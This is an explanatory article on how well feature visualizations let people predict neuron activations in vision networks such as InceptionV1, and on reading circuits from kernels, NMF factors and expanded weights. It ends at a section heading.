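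People can beat chance without references by using what they know about photographs. InceptionV1 learned to recognize objects, so covering the main object usually reduces a neuron's activation more than covering the background. Always choosing the copy with the main object visible gives 63% accuracy, as does always choosing the copy whose patch hides the more uniform region. Neither rule uses any information about the neuron, and people shown visualizations score only four or five percentage points higher.

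Careless participants don't seem to explain the low scores. The two experts did only 1 to 6 points better than the crowdworkers, who typically spent 4 to 9 seconds on a trial. The researchers also measured agreement between participants with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The averages were at most 0.40, and people who saw only synthetic images agreed relatively little. Two researchers may therefore form different ideas of what a neuron does from the same visualization.

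Accuracy varied widely between neurons. People did clearly worse than chance for one neuron in the second module, but very well for one in the eighth, whose reference images seemed to share a yellow-and-black pattern. Within most neurons, the kind of reference image made little difference. People also tended to do better when the two patches differed more in their effect on the neuron. The average accuracy of 68% is therefore weak evidence about any particular label. A researcher who wants to rely on the label "wheel detector" can run the covering test on the neuron with that label.

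The patch limits what the test can show. It is 40% as wide as the image, so it can hide a dog's eyes, ears and snout at once. A person who thinks the neuron detects eyes then gets the same score as one who thinks it detects heads. If a neuron responds to a texture that fills the frame, no single patch can remove the texture. For 97.8% of the covered photographs, the network's top five categories overlapped with those for the original, which suggests that the patches did not make the photographs so unnatural that the network processed them abnormally. This check is lenient, though, since one shared category might be enough to pass.

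### A rerun with output neurons

*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023), which introduced MACO, repeated the covering test with 174 participants. The test used output neurons for 19 ImageNet categories, such as "peacock" and "broccoli", in VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer, which relies on attention instead of convolution. Compared with no images, standard Fourier visualizations did not help participants significantly. MACO visualizations did, multiplying the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5, or by about 2 when a transparency mask hid their less important areas.

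This is the best evidence that a better visualization method can improve predictions of this kind. But the neurons in the experiment stand for named categories, so a participant who recognizes a peacock in the visualization has found the right label. A neuron in the middle of a network may not correspond to anything we have a word for.

In a pilot for the same study, which used the original patch placement, people who saw no references were right in 83% of trials because the less harmful patch often landed on the background. Fel and colleagues therefore moved that patch to another object or a different part of the same object. A score on the covering test is hard to interpret without the score of people who saw no references.

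### Recognizing photographs that activate a neuron

The covering test grew out of comments on an easier experiment. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people two different photographs, one that activated an InceptionV1 neuron very strongly and one that activated it very weakly. Participants used reference images from both extremes to pick the photograph with the stronger activation. They were right 92% of the time with photographs as references, 82% with synthetic images and close to 50% with no references. They were also faster and more confident with photographs than with synthetic images.

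The advantage of photographs held across several variations. People familiar with convolutional networks did no better than laypeople. Scores were slightly higher for neurons hand-picked as easy to interpret than for random ones, but the difference was not significant. With one strongly activating reference image instead of nine of each kind, scores fell to 73% for photographs and about 64% for synthetic images. Borowski and colleagues say they were often surprised that participants found the right answer, and could not tell how they had done it.

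| Experiment | Task | Natural references | Synthetic references | No references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, 10 people in a lab | Pick the strongly activating photograph | 92% | 82% | Near 50% |
| Borowski and colleagues, 23 people in a lab | Same | 91% | 72% | Not tested |
| Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 260 crowdworkers | Same | 84% | 65% | Not tested |
| Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 250 crowdworkers | Pick the better-placed patch | 66–67% | 67–68% | 60% |

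Crowdworkers did 19 points better with photographs than with feature visualizations in the recognition task, but no better in the covering task. One plausible reason is that a person can solve the recognition task by matching photographs with photographs, without knowing which part of them matters. This helps little in the covering task, where both candidates are copies of the same scene.

Geirhos and colleagues suggest that their similarity results may explain the advantage of photographs. They point out that above-chance scores don't contradict their theorems about what visualizations can guarantee, because a person's guesses can happen to be right about a particular neuron, and the experiments used photographs that drew its strongest and weakest responses.

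### Less extreme photographs

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), a larger study, showed how much depends on those extremes. It used the recognition task on 767 neurons from nine models and collected over 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed all quality checks. With natural references, people scored around 80% for every model. They scored lower with synthetic references for all nine, including a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, even though earlier work had suggested that such training should give cleaner visualizations. No model was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, although the others were larger and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million.

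For two of the models, the researchers then made the task slightly harder by using less extreme test photographs. Instead of the most and least activating photographs in ImageNet, they chose ones a little further inside the range, with the strongly activating one at about the 99th percentile. The reference images stayed as extreme as before. Scores with natural references dropped sharply, and scores with synthetic references fell almost to chance. Neurons that were easy to interpret in the original task were not necessarily easy to interpret in the harder one.

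This result matters more for circuits than the main comparison does, because an account of a connection is supposed to hold for ordinary photographs, most of which activate a neuron far below its maximum. The harder task would be unfair if moderately activating photographs involved a different kind of stimulus. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel checked the distributions of activations and found a single peak with a smooth tail and no separate cluster of strongly activating images. That makes a different kind of stimulus less likely, but a smooth distribution can still contain several kinds.

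### Automated scores

Testing each of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 neurons on people would cost about $25,000, so researchers have looked for automatic substitutes. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) replaced the participants with a measure of image similarity, which agreed with human judgments for the early layers of a ResNet50.

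Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, developed this into the Machine Interpretability Score. Let $q^+$ and $q^-$ be the strongly and weakly activating test photographs, $E^+$ and $E^-$ the two sets of reference images, and $s(q, E)$ the average similarity between a test photograph and a set. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

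$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big[\,s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-) - s(q^-,E^+) + s(q^-,E^-)\,\big]\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\alpha$ is a constant fitted to human data. The choice is easy when each test photograph looks like its own set and unlike the other. A neuron's score is the average of $p$ over 20 such tasks.

The score correlates with human results at 0.80 across individual neurons, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data allows. The researchers also used the score to predict the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested neurons in each of two networks. In a test with 236 new participants, people did best on the neurons predicted to be easy and worst on those predicted to be hard, with random neurons in between.

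They then scored more than 70 million neurons and similar units in 835 models. InceptionV1 scored highest, and models that classify ImageNet more accurately tended to score lower. Much of the research on circuits has therefore used an unusually favorable network, InceptionV1. However, *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), which checked its automated measures against user studies, reports that smaller and less accurate convolutional networks are usually less interpretable.

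The Machine Interpretability Score automates the recognition task, not the covering task. It measures whether a neuron's most activating images look alike, without identifying which part of them the neuron responds to. A high score is a reason to expect people to agree on a label, but that label could still name the wrong part of the image.

### Experiments from 2024 to 2026

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the recognition task. They replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each neuron's range, which carry almost no information about what activates it. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. They could still see the weakly activating references, so they could rule out the wrong photograph without knowing what the neuron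 responds to. In the 2023 study, participants scored higher for ResNet-50 than for this transformer, 83% to 80%, but subtracting the 60.0% and 53.6% baselines reverses the order.

In their own experiments, Colin and colleagues removed the second photograph. Participants saw a synthetic visualization, nine photographs and heatmaps of where the feature was active. They then either clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected it to be active or described it in their own words. The heatmaps came from a method that covers random parts of the image many times and records the response, so the clicking task closely resembles the covering test, except that participants could choose any location instead of one of two options. Scores for six vision transformers ranged from 71 to 86, where chance is 50. This is encouraging, but everyone saw all three kinds of explanation, so we can't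 tell from the experiment how much the visualization contributed. The experiment also tested features from sparse autoencoders rather than single neurons.

The study found that people's confidence is a poor guide to their understanding. Of the six models, DINOv2 received the most confident descriptions, but it came last both in the clicking task and in how well people's descriptions agreed. The same caution applies to the pilot in which Zhou and colleagues compared their generated images with MACO's. Four people and two AI models rated how clear each set's common theme was on a scale from 1 to 4. A clear theme makes a label easier to write, but the pilot didn't test whether anyone could use the label to predict an activation.

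*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) compared single neurons in convolutional networks with directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons in the same layer. Across 481 participants and two networks, people recognized the common pattern in a direction's top-activating photographs more reliably than in a neuron's, especially in deeper layers. Some of the poor scores in the older experiments may therefore come from trying to explain single neurons, and not only from the images used to explain them.

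### Predicting one neuron from another

No participant in these experiments had to predict how one neuron affects another. A patch over the wheels changes the activations of many upstream neurons at once, so a participant can correctly predict that a car neuron will fire less without knowing which of those neurons caused the drop.

A test of whether people can predict one neuron's effect on another could keep the same format. A participant would see a photograph, the visualization of a downstream neuron and the visualizations of two upstream neurons. They would predict which upstream neuron, if set to zero, would change the downstream neuron's activation more on this photograph, and whether that activation would rise or fall. The experimenter would find the correct answer by setting each upstream neuron to zero in turn and running the network again.

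The covering test suggests which controls to include. People might choose the upstream neuron whose visualization looks more like part of the downstream neuron's. The experimenter should therefore measure how accurate that rule is on its own, and include pairs that look equally related but have very different kernels. One group should see only the visualizations, a second the visualizations and the kernels, and a third the correct kernels with visualizations borrowed from other neurons.

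Participants should not see the upstream activations. In adjacent layers with only a ReLU between them, anyone with the kernels, the activation maps and the downstream neuron's total input could calculate the intervention's effect exactly without knowing what any neuron detects. Without the activations, participants have to work out from the photograph and the labels which upstream neurons are firing, then use the kernels to judge the effect. If people with the right visualizations did no better than those with the borrowed ones, the labels would not be improving their predictions.

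## Reading connections from the weights between visualized neurons

To explain a connection from its kernel, a researcher has to know what the neurons at both ends respond to. First-layer weights are easy to interpret because they multiply the red, green and blue values of pixels, so researchers can display them as small color images. In later layers, each weight multiplies the activity of another neuron, so its meaning depends on what that neuron responds to. *Visualizing Weights* suggests that difficulties like this one kept researchers from looking at weights beyond the first layer, and describes the work on InceptionV1 as the first to read meaningful algorithms from them.

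Olah describes two steps in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, first understanding all the neurons correctly and then understanding the weights between them. He estimates that the InceptionV1 team understood about 30% of the model's neurons quite well, and about 80% of those in the early layers, so the best-documented connections are mostly early ones.

### The procedure

For a single neuron, the procedure is as follows:

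1. Choose a downstream neuron, for example a curve detector.
2. Rank the upstream neurons by the size of their kernels to it, and keep the largest few.
3. Label the downstream neuron and the remaining upstream neurons with their feature visualizations.
4. Read the signs, which show whether the upstream neuron excites or inhibits the downstream one.
5. Read the layout. The position of a weight in the kernel shows where in the downstream neuron's window the upstream neuron must fire to have that effect.

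One common measure of a kernel's size is its L2 norm,

$$\|K_{ij}\| = \sqrt{\sum_{u,v} K_{ij}(u,v)^2}.$$

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), an article about one family of neurons in InceptionV1, uses this norm to find the neurons most strongly connected to that family. Squaring the weights keeps positive and negative ones from canceling out.

The following invented kernel shows why that matters, and how much of the reading comes from the label:

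$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the upstream neuron has an activation of 1 at some of the nine positions and 0 at the rest. The kernel then adds these amounts to the downstream neuron's total:

| Where the upstream neuron fires | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Along the diagonal from top left to bottom right | 3 |
| Along the other diagonal | 0 |
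| Along any one row or column | 0 |
| At all nine positions | 0 |
| At the center only | 1 |
| At the two positions just above the first diagonal | −1 |

A line along the preferred diagonal gives 3. A line along the other diagonal gives 0, because it crosses the center (weight 1) and two corners (weight −0.5 each). The negative weights also prevent a response when the upstream neuron fires everywhere. If the bias were −2 and there were no other inputs, only the complete diagonal in this table would bring the downstream neuron above zero.

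The nine weights add up to 0, so ranking kernels by their sum would make this connection look unimportant, but its L2 norm is about 2.1.

The kernel specifies a diagonal arrangement, but what the downstream neuron detects also depends on the upstream feature. If the upstream neuron fires for short strokes along the diagonal, the downstream neuron responds to a long diagonal line. With the same kernel, if the upstream neuron fires for short strokes at right angles to the diagonal, the downstream neuron responds to something like the rungs of a tilted ladder. If the upstream neuron fires for green dots, the downstream neuron responds to a diagonal row of green dots.

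### How early curve detectors drive later ones

The standard example of reading connections this way comes from the curve detectors in module 3b. They respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, and their main inputs are line detectors and simpler curve detectors in module 3a, the layer before. Once the 1×1 squeezing step is multiplied out, the connection between two neurons in this circuit is a 5×5 kernel.

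Olah and colleagues start with an early and a later curve detector of the same orientation. The positive weights in the kernel connecting them form a curve, and the surrounding weights are small and negative or close to zero. Olah and colleagues interpret this as a check for "tangent curves", in which the early detector excites the later one when it fires at each point along the larger curve. The early detector covers only a short stretch, and the kernel combines its responses at several positions into evidence for a longer curve.

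When the early detector prefers the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative. This inhibition probably helps separate shapes that look similar up close. A shallow arc that bends upward and one that bends downward contain many edges at nearly the same angle, so a neuron with only excitatory inputs could easily respond to both.

When the two detectors have similar but not identical orientations, the positive weights between them are often larger on the side of the curve where the detectors line up better. Most people would not expect this detail from the labels alone, but it makes geometric sense.

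The kernels also rotate. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, show four early and four later curve detectors, spaced 90 degrees apart, and the kernels between them. Pairs with the same orientation have excitatory kernels, and pairs with opposite orientations have inhibitory ones. If we turn both the upstream and the downstream orientation by 90 degrees, the pattern of weights turns by 90 degrees as well. Writing $K_{\theta,\phi}$ for the kernel from an early detector at angle $\theta$ to a later one at angle $\phi$, and $R$ for a quarter turn of the grid, this means

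$$K_{\theta+90^\circ,\;\phi+90^\circ} \approx R\,K_{\theta,\phi}.$$

InceptionV1 does not force differently oriented neurons to use rotated copies of each other's weights, so the network must have learned this pattern from data. The rotation is good evidence for the interpretation because researchers had established the detectors' orientations separately, by rotating photographs and drawing artificial curves. If the orientation labels were badly wrong, the weights would be unlikely to rotate in step with them.

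Olah and colleagues say they chose these four detectors to make the circuit as simple as possible, with clean weights and even spacing, so the diagram does not show how clean a typical kernel in the family is. A regular pattern in the largest kernels also does not show how much of a detector's activation on real photographs comes from them. For example, the same detectors respond slightly to lines perpendicular to the curve, which does not follow from the tangent rule. *Curve Circuits* (2021) takes the reverse approach, with a hand-built network that approximates the natural curve detectors' responses.

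### Windows above wheels

The car neuron that Olah and colleagues describe is deeper in the network, in module 4c, and responds to windows above wheels. The visualizations show which car parts are involved, and the kernels show how those parts must be arranged.

A simplified version with one column of three positions shows the difference this makes. Let the kernel from a window detector be $(1, 0, -1)$ from top to bottom, and the kernel from a wheel detector be $(-1, 0, 1)$. An upright car has windows at the top and wheels at the bottom, which gives $1 + 1 = 2$. An upside-down car gives −2, and a stack of tires with wheels at the top and bottom gives 0. If both kernels were $(1, 1, 1)$, the upright and upside-down cars would each give 2, and the neuron would respond equally to a jumble of car parts. Both pairs of kernels could have the same two labels next to them.

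If this reading is correct, turning a photograph of a car upside down should reduce the neuron's activation, which anyone with the network can test. We can't calculate the size of the drop from the kernels alone, because other neurons also contribute and the detectors for windows and wheels may respond less to upside-down parts.

A weight diagram with one grid per upstream neuron becomes crowded when many neurons contribute. An alternative is to fix a position in the kernel and consider the weights from all upstream neurons at that position together. These weights form a list $K_{1j}(u,v), K_{2j}(u,v), \dots$, and the computer can synthesize an image that maximizes the weighted sum

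$$\sum_i K_{ij}(u,v)\, a_i.$$

Repeating this for every position produces a grid of small images, each showing what excites the neuron at that position. For the car neuron, the grid in *Visualizing Weights* shows window-like images above wheel-like ones. Such a grid gives a quick overview of hundreds of kernels, but if one position responds to several very different things, a single image can't show them all. The images also leave out most of the inhibition. An upstream neuron with a negative weight lowers the sum when it fires, so the optimization avoids whatever would activate it.

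### Families of neurons and matrix factorization

Researchers often study a family of related neurons instead of a single one. The simplest way to display the weights is a table of kernels, with upstream neurons along one side and downstream neurons along the other. Such a table makes it easy to see the rotation of the curve detectors' weights, which would be hard to notice in any single kernel.

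For larger groups, researchers summarize the kernels with non-negative matrix factorization, or NMF. This method approximates a large table of numbers as a combination of a few patterns. In the one-sided version used for weights, each pattern (called a factor) has two parts. One is a list of how much each upstream neuron belongs to the factor, and these numbers cannot be negative. The other is a spatial layout for each downstream neuron, which can contain both positive and negative weights. In symbols,

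$$K_{ij}(u,v) \approx \sum_{f} C_{fi}\, S_{fj}(u,v), \qquad C_{fi} \ge 0,$$

where $C_{fi}$ is the share of upstream neuron $i$ in factor $f$, and $S_{fj}$ is the layout with which factor $f$ connects to downstream neuron $j$. Upstream neurons that connect to the family in the same spatial pattern end up in the same factor. Because the shares cannot be negative, all the members of a factor push in the same direction at each position.

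The best-known application is to high-low frequency detectors. These neurons respond when one side of their receptive field contains fine detail (high spatial frequency) and the other side is smooth or blurry (low frequency). A sharp hummingbird against an out-of-focus background activates them, and so does the brushed metal of an MP3 player next to its shiny screen. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* identifies 15 in module 3a that together cover all orientations.

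The weights suggest that a neuron detecting a change from fine to smooth texture in a particular direction combines neurons that respond to fine or smooth texture regardless of direction. It gets its own direction from where the kernel places them. It could instead have combined smaller detectors that already respond to such a change in a particular direction. For one detector, though, most of the strongest upstream neurons fall into two groups. One group excites it on the left and inhibits it on the right, and the other does the opposite. The same two groups appear for the other detectors in the family, with the layout rotated to a different angle.

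NMF makes this grouping explicit. Six detectors with 3×3 kernels over 192 upstream neurons have $6 \times 9 \times 192 = 10{,}368$ weights. Two factors reduce these to $2 \times 192 = 384$ shares and $2 \times 6 \times 9 = 108$ layout weights. One factor consists mainly of neurons that respond to fine texture, and its five largest shares are 0.93, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59 and 0.55. The other consists mainly of neurons that respond to smooth texture, and its largest shares are between 0.34 and 0.44. The two factors have nearly opposite layouts, so where one excites a detector, the other inhibits it.

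To name the factors, the researchers generated artificial textures of varying frequency and rotation and measured each factor's response, instead of relying on visualizations. The high-frequency factor responded to high frequencies and the low-frequency factor to low ones, mostly regardless of rotation. The theorems of Geirhos and colleagues show the need for this kind of measurement, because it covers a range of inputs instead of only the extremes.

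The two-part design is unlikely to be just a result of InceptionV1's bottleneck, a 1×1 convolution that reduces the number of upstream maps before the 3×3 convolution. This sequence already resembles a factorization, so it might have produced such a neat result by itself. But the researchers found similar pairs of factors in AlexNet, an earlier ImageNet network, and in versions of InceptionV3 and ResNet, including networks without this bottleneck.

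NMF can also give a quick view of a single neuron's incoming weights. *Weight Banding*, an article about the last convolutional layers of vision networks, uses NMF to reduce each neuron's incoming weights to three factors and displays them as red, green and blue. The picture shows horizontal stripes in the weights, but not what the upstream neurons respond to.

*Visualizing Weights* lists several disadvantages of factoring. A factor can mix things that a researcher would want to keep apart. For example, a boundary detector is excited by high-low frequency detectors of both directions, and a basic factorization puts both into one component. Factors are also harder to follow through the next step of the computation, because each factor is a weighted sum of neurons, while ReLU acts on each neuron separately. Finally, each downstream neuron or family gets its own set of factors, so a researcher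 has to translate them back into neurons to combine the results into an account of the whole network.

### Large weights and active neurons

A direct weight shows only how the downstream neuron's total input would change if the upstream neuron became more active. On an actual image, the upstream neuron contributes the weight times its activation, so even a large weight contributes nothing when the activation is zero.

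Suppose neuron A connects to a downstream neuron with a weight of 2 and has an average activation of 0.1, while neuron B connects to it with a weight of 0.5 and has an average activation of 4. On average, A contributes 0.2 to the downstream neuron's input and B contributes 2, so ranking the two by weight would wrongly suggest that A contributes more.

Weight size is also partly arbitrary. In a stack of convolutions and ReLUs, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 makes its activation ten times as large. If we also divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network computes exactly the same output for every image, but the neuron's outgoing kernels are a tenth of their original size and may drop out of the ranking. We can therefore compare the sizes of kernels from different upstream neurons fairly only if those neurons have similar ranges of activation.

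One correction is to multiply each weight by how active its upstream neuron is on real data. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) includes this measure, called expected attribution, among several methods that take little compute for picking out the weights that matter. It handles neurons A and B correctly. It can still miss a neuron that rarely fires but determines the outcome when it does, as a detector of something uncommon in the dataset might.

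Some large weights may exist only because the network had to squeeze many signals through a narrow layer. Olah, Turner and Conerly call these interference weights. *Characterizing Interference Weights in a Tiny Language Model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) gives a clear example from a one-layer language model. The largest direct weight from the word fragment "IN" raises the score for "utions" as the next fragment. But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight makes the predictions worse whenever it has an effect. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a feature in another language model. The feature's strongest connections from individual words were essentially random, and those words did not activate it. Both works also include cases where the largest weights match the model's behavior well.

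These are language models, and their weights connect words and learned features rather than neurons in a convolutional network, but InceptionV1 also has narrow layers. In module 3b, the 256 kernels leading to a curve detector are all mixtures of the same 32 kernels because of the 1×1 squeezing step. A strong connection from one upstream neuron will therefore give similar kernels to other neurons that feed the same narrow maps, whether or not those kernels are useful. Some kernels in a weight diagram could be side effects of this. Even if these are rare, a researcher should check how active the upstream neuron is before explaining its kernel.

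In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the largest weights matter most to a network's accuracy, though not whether they matter most to a particular neuron's activation. The paper uses "neuron" for a single weight. They removed weights one at a time from LeNet-5 (a small early convolutional network) and two ResNets, and measured how much accuracy fell. At most about a quarter of the weights in the top 10% by size were also in the top 10% by effect on accuracy. The overlap would be about 10% if size were irrelevant, so size predicted importance only weakly. Removing a single weight from a large network hardly changes its accuracy, which makes the ranking by effect noisy and probably lowers the overlap.

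The largest weights clearly mattered as a group. When the researchers removed the top 10% and retrained the remaining weights, the networks did not recover, but they could compensate for losing any other tenth. In the ResNets, most of the lasting damage came from removing a narrow band around the top 0.1%. These rankings pool the weights from all layers, so they might partly identify important layers whose weights tend to be large. The study did not test the comparison used in a weight diagram, which is only between kernels that lead to one neuron.

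Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, show that how well the size of a neuron's weights predicts its importance depends on the network's size and training. They trained small fully connected networks on handwritten digits and estimated each neuron's contribution to accuracy with Shapley values. In a network with about 50 hidden neurons, just enough for the task, the average size of a neuron's weights had almost no correlation with its contribution. The correlation was higher in larger networks, and high at every size when training included a penalty on large weights. The penalty shrinks weights that contribute little, so weights that stay large are more likely to matter.

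### What the small weights might add up to

Step 2 of the procedure discards most of the kernels. *Visualizing Weights* treats this as a practical necessity because there are too many small weights for anyone to look at them all. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) calls manual analysis of weights impractical for large-scale models in general. Whether discarding these kernels matters depends on how their small contributions combine.

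Suppose a curve detector has 6,400 weights, and on some image five large weights of 1 and 600 small weights of size 0.01 all meet upstream activations of 1. The large weights contribute 5 in total. If the signs of the small weights are effectively random, their contributions mostly cancel, and their sum will typically have a size of about $0.01 \times \sqrt{600} \approx 0.25$, which we could ignore. If the small weights all have the same sign, their sum has a size of 6, more than that of the large weights. We can't distinguish these cases by looking at the sizes of individual weights, since every small weight has size 0.01 in both.

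The second case is plausible. Many upstream neurons might each respond weakly to fur, and a curve detector could have a small negative weight from every one of them. No single kernel would look important, but together they would stop the detector from firing on fur. A researcher who read only the five largest kernels would wrongly conclude that the detector responds to curves anywhere, including on animals.

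The best measurements so far come from the tiny language model. Turner, Wu and Batson found helpful and harmful weights across the entire range of sizes, so no cutoff by size would separate them. When they removed the 70% of weights with the least estimated effect on the model's output, the loss rose by only about 0.01, compared with a loss of about 3.3 at the end of training. Removing the smallest 70% did far more damage. Most of the weights in that model were therefore dispensable, but they were not simply the smallest ones. In the smaller simulated networks of Olah, Turner and Conerly, the useful weights and the interference weights also overlapped in size when the task was suitably complex.

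For InceptionV1, the corresponding test is to keep only the kernels in the weight diagram and measure how well they preserve the neuron's activation on real photographs. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) selects kernels to preserve a neuron's response, and uses the magnitude of a kernel's weights only as a baseline for methods that take the images into account.

### Labels that make a kernel look meaningful

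Even a large weight from an active neuron can mislead a reader who relies on an oversimplified label. For example, *High-Low Frequency Detectors* presents neuron 376 in module 3b as an object boundary detector and shows how high-low frequency detectors contribute to it. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, describes the same neuron as responding to boundaries with a preference for fur on one side. A sparse autoencoder trained on the layer split it into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. High-low frequency detectors do excite the neuron, so the original reading of the kernels isn't wrong. But someone who has only the label "boundary detector" will look for kernels that fit it, and may overlook kernels from fur detectors or dismiss them as noise.

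People are also good at finding explanations after the fact. If curve detectors excite a dog-head detector, they might be detecting the outline of the skull. If they inhibit it, they might be helping it exclude round objects such as balls. An interpretation that could fit either sign of the weight is not evidence that the label is right. Both versions would look reasonable in a diagram, particularly one that shows only a few kernels chosen for clarity.

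Reading a kernel is more informative when the neurons' labels imply a specific pattern that the kernel could contradict. For example, neuron 181 in the layer before module 3a appears from its visualization to be a texture contrast detector, with a spatial structure of its own. If a high-low frequency detector used that structure, the kernel between them should contain a solid positive stripe down the middle. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports that the kernel instead has the layout typical of neurons that respond to fine texture, perhaps with a slight positive bias overall. The paper concludes that neuron 181 probably contributes because it responds more strongly to high frequencies, whatever else it detects.

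Reading connections from weights depends largely on neurons having one main meaning. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of how networks store more features than they have neurons, argues that the original analysis of InceptionV1's circuits was possible only because the weights connected such neurons. Researchers chose those neurons partly because they were easy to label, so the success of weight diagrams for curves and frequency contrasts is weak evidence that the same procedure will work on a randomly chosen neuron. A fairer test would be to pick a downstream neuron at random, have a researcher write down the expected signs and layouts of its weights from the visualizations alone, and then check them against the actual weights.

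## Connections that run through several layers

Most of the InceptionV1 kernels in a weight diagram already span more than one layer because of the 1×1 squeezing step. In module 3a, Szegedy and colleagues put only 16 squeezed maps directly before the 5×5 kernels. Each map mixes information from many upstream neurons, so it often responds to several unrelated things and is hard to label. *Visualizing Weights* recommends skipping over such narrow layers to the wider layer before them.

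Branches cause a similar problem over longer distances. A neuron in module 3a can affect a neuron in module 4a through any of the 480 neurons in module 3b's parallel branches, so no single kernel connects the two.

### Multiplying the weights together

The simplest solution is to multiply the weights along each route and add up the routes, as if there were no ReLUs in between. *Visualizing Weights* calls the results expanded weights. For an upstream neuron $i$, middle neurons $m$ and a downstream neuron $j$,

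$$E_{ij}(s) = \sum_m \sum_{u+v=s} K_{im}(u)\,K_{mj}(v).$$

Here $u$ is the shift in position between the upstream and middle neurons, $v$ is the shift between the middle and downstream neurons, and $s$ is the total shift. Two 3×3 kernels combine into a 5×5 grid, because each allows a shift of up to one position in any direction.

In practice, researchers compute expanded weights as gradients. Without ReLUs, the input to the downstream neuron is a weighted sum of upstream activations plus a constant, and the gradient of a weighted sum is its list of weights:

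$$\frac{\partial z_j(x)}{\partial a_i(x+s)} = E_{ij}(s).$$

The researcher removes each nonlinear step or replaces it with a similar linear one, such as average pooling instead of max pooling. A single backward pass from one position of the downstream neuron then gives the weights from all upstream neurons. These weights are the same for every image.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* interprets an expanded weight as the influence the upstream neuron would have if the neurons in between had fired, but acknowledges that this is not a great approximation of the network's behavior. Suppose an upstream neuron with an activation of 1 feeds two squeezed maps with weights 0.5 and −1, and these feed the downstream neuron with weights 2 and 0.5. The expanded weight is $0.5 \times 2 - 1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. But if the squeezed maps have no other input, the second one receives −1, which ReLU sets to zero.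 The actual effect is then $0.5 \times 2 = 1$, twice the expanded weight.

Despite such errors, expanded weights can reveal a simpler structure than the kernels between adjacent layers do. Neuron 208 in module 3b detects a black-and-white center. Its strongest weights from module 3a come from several neurons that distinguish black and white from color, but the kernels connecting them to neuron 208 don't show how they make the distinction. The expanded weights from one layer further back show that, together, these connections detect the absence of color in the center. Color detectors inhibit the black-and-white detectors, which excite neuron 208, so multiplying the weights gives a negative expanded weight from the color detectors to neuron 208.

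The sign of an expanded weight is more reliable than its size. If a black-and-white detector computes $\text{ReLU}(1 - c)$, where $c$ is the amount of color, and excites neuron 208 with a weight of 2, the expanded weight from color to neuron 208 is −2. Raising $c$ from 0 to 1 lowers the neuron's input by 2. Raising it from 1 to 3 has no further effect because the detector already outputs 0, although the expanded weight implies another drop of 4.

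Expanded weights across many layers often form smooth, rounded patterns. *Visualizing Weights* describes these patterns as typical and compares them to electron orbitals. The meaning of the patterns is unclear. Convolving kernels with each other tends to blur them, so the calculation itself may cause part of the smoothness.

### When routes cancel out

Expanded weights can also be 0 even when a connection is strong. Let $p$ and $q$ be the activations of two upstream neurons. Two middle neurons compute $\text{ReLU}(p-q)$ and $\text{ReLU}(q-p)$, and the output is their sum, $|p-q|$, which depends on both upstream neurons. One route from $p$ has a weight of 1 and the other −1, so the expanded weight from $p$ is 0. The same is true of $q$. But when $p = 3$ and $q = 0$, the output is 3, and removing $p$ lowers it to 0.

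The boundary detectors in InceptionV1 have nearly the same structure. Neuron 345 in module 3b detects vertical boundaries and is excited by high-low frequency detectors. One of these responds when a fine-texture neuron is active to the left of a boundary, and is silent when the same neuron is more active to the right. Another does the opposite. Neuron 345 adds their outputs, so it responds whichever side the fine texture is on.

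*Visualizing Weights* demonstrates the cancellation with neuron 89, in the layer before module 3a. This neuron strongly influences the high-low frequency detectors that feed neuron 345, a boundary detector, but its influence largely disappears from the expanded weights to neuron 345. In the actual network, fine texture can excite or inhibit neuron 345, depending on what is on the other side of the boundary.

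This kind of failure may be common. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* ranked the neurons in module 3b by the total size of their weights from high-low frequency detectors, and eight of the top 20 help to detect boundaries. The same cancellation should affect any neuron that responds to a contrast in either direction, such as one that detects an edge whichever side is darker.

Adding up positive and negative routes separately can catch such cases. For $p$ this gives 1 and −1 instead of 0. It shows that $p$ could have an influence in either direction, but not which direction applies to a particular image.

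A connection can also look more important than it is when another route cancels its effect. In the small language model studied in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, the largest positive direct weights to one feature came from the positions of words in the text. A second route, through the model's attention layer, almost canceled the variation in the positions' contribution, so position influenced the feature much less than the direct weights suggested.

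### Gradients with the ReLUs left in

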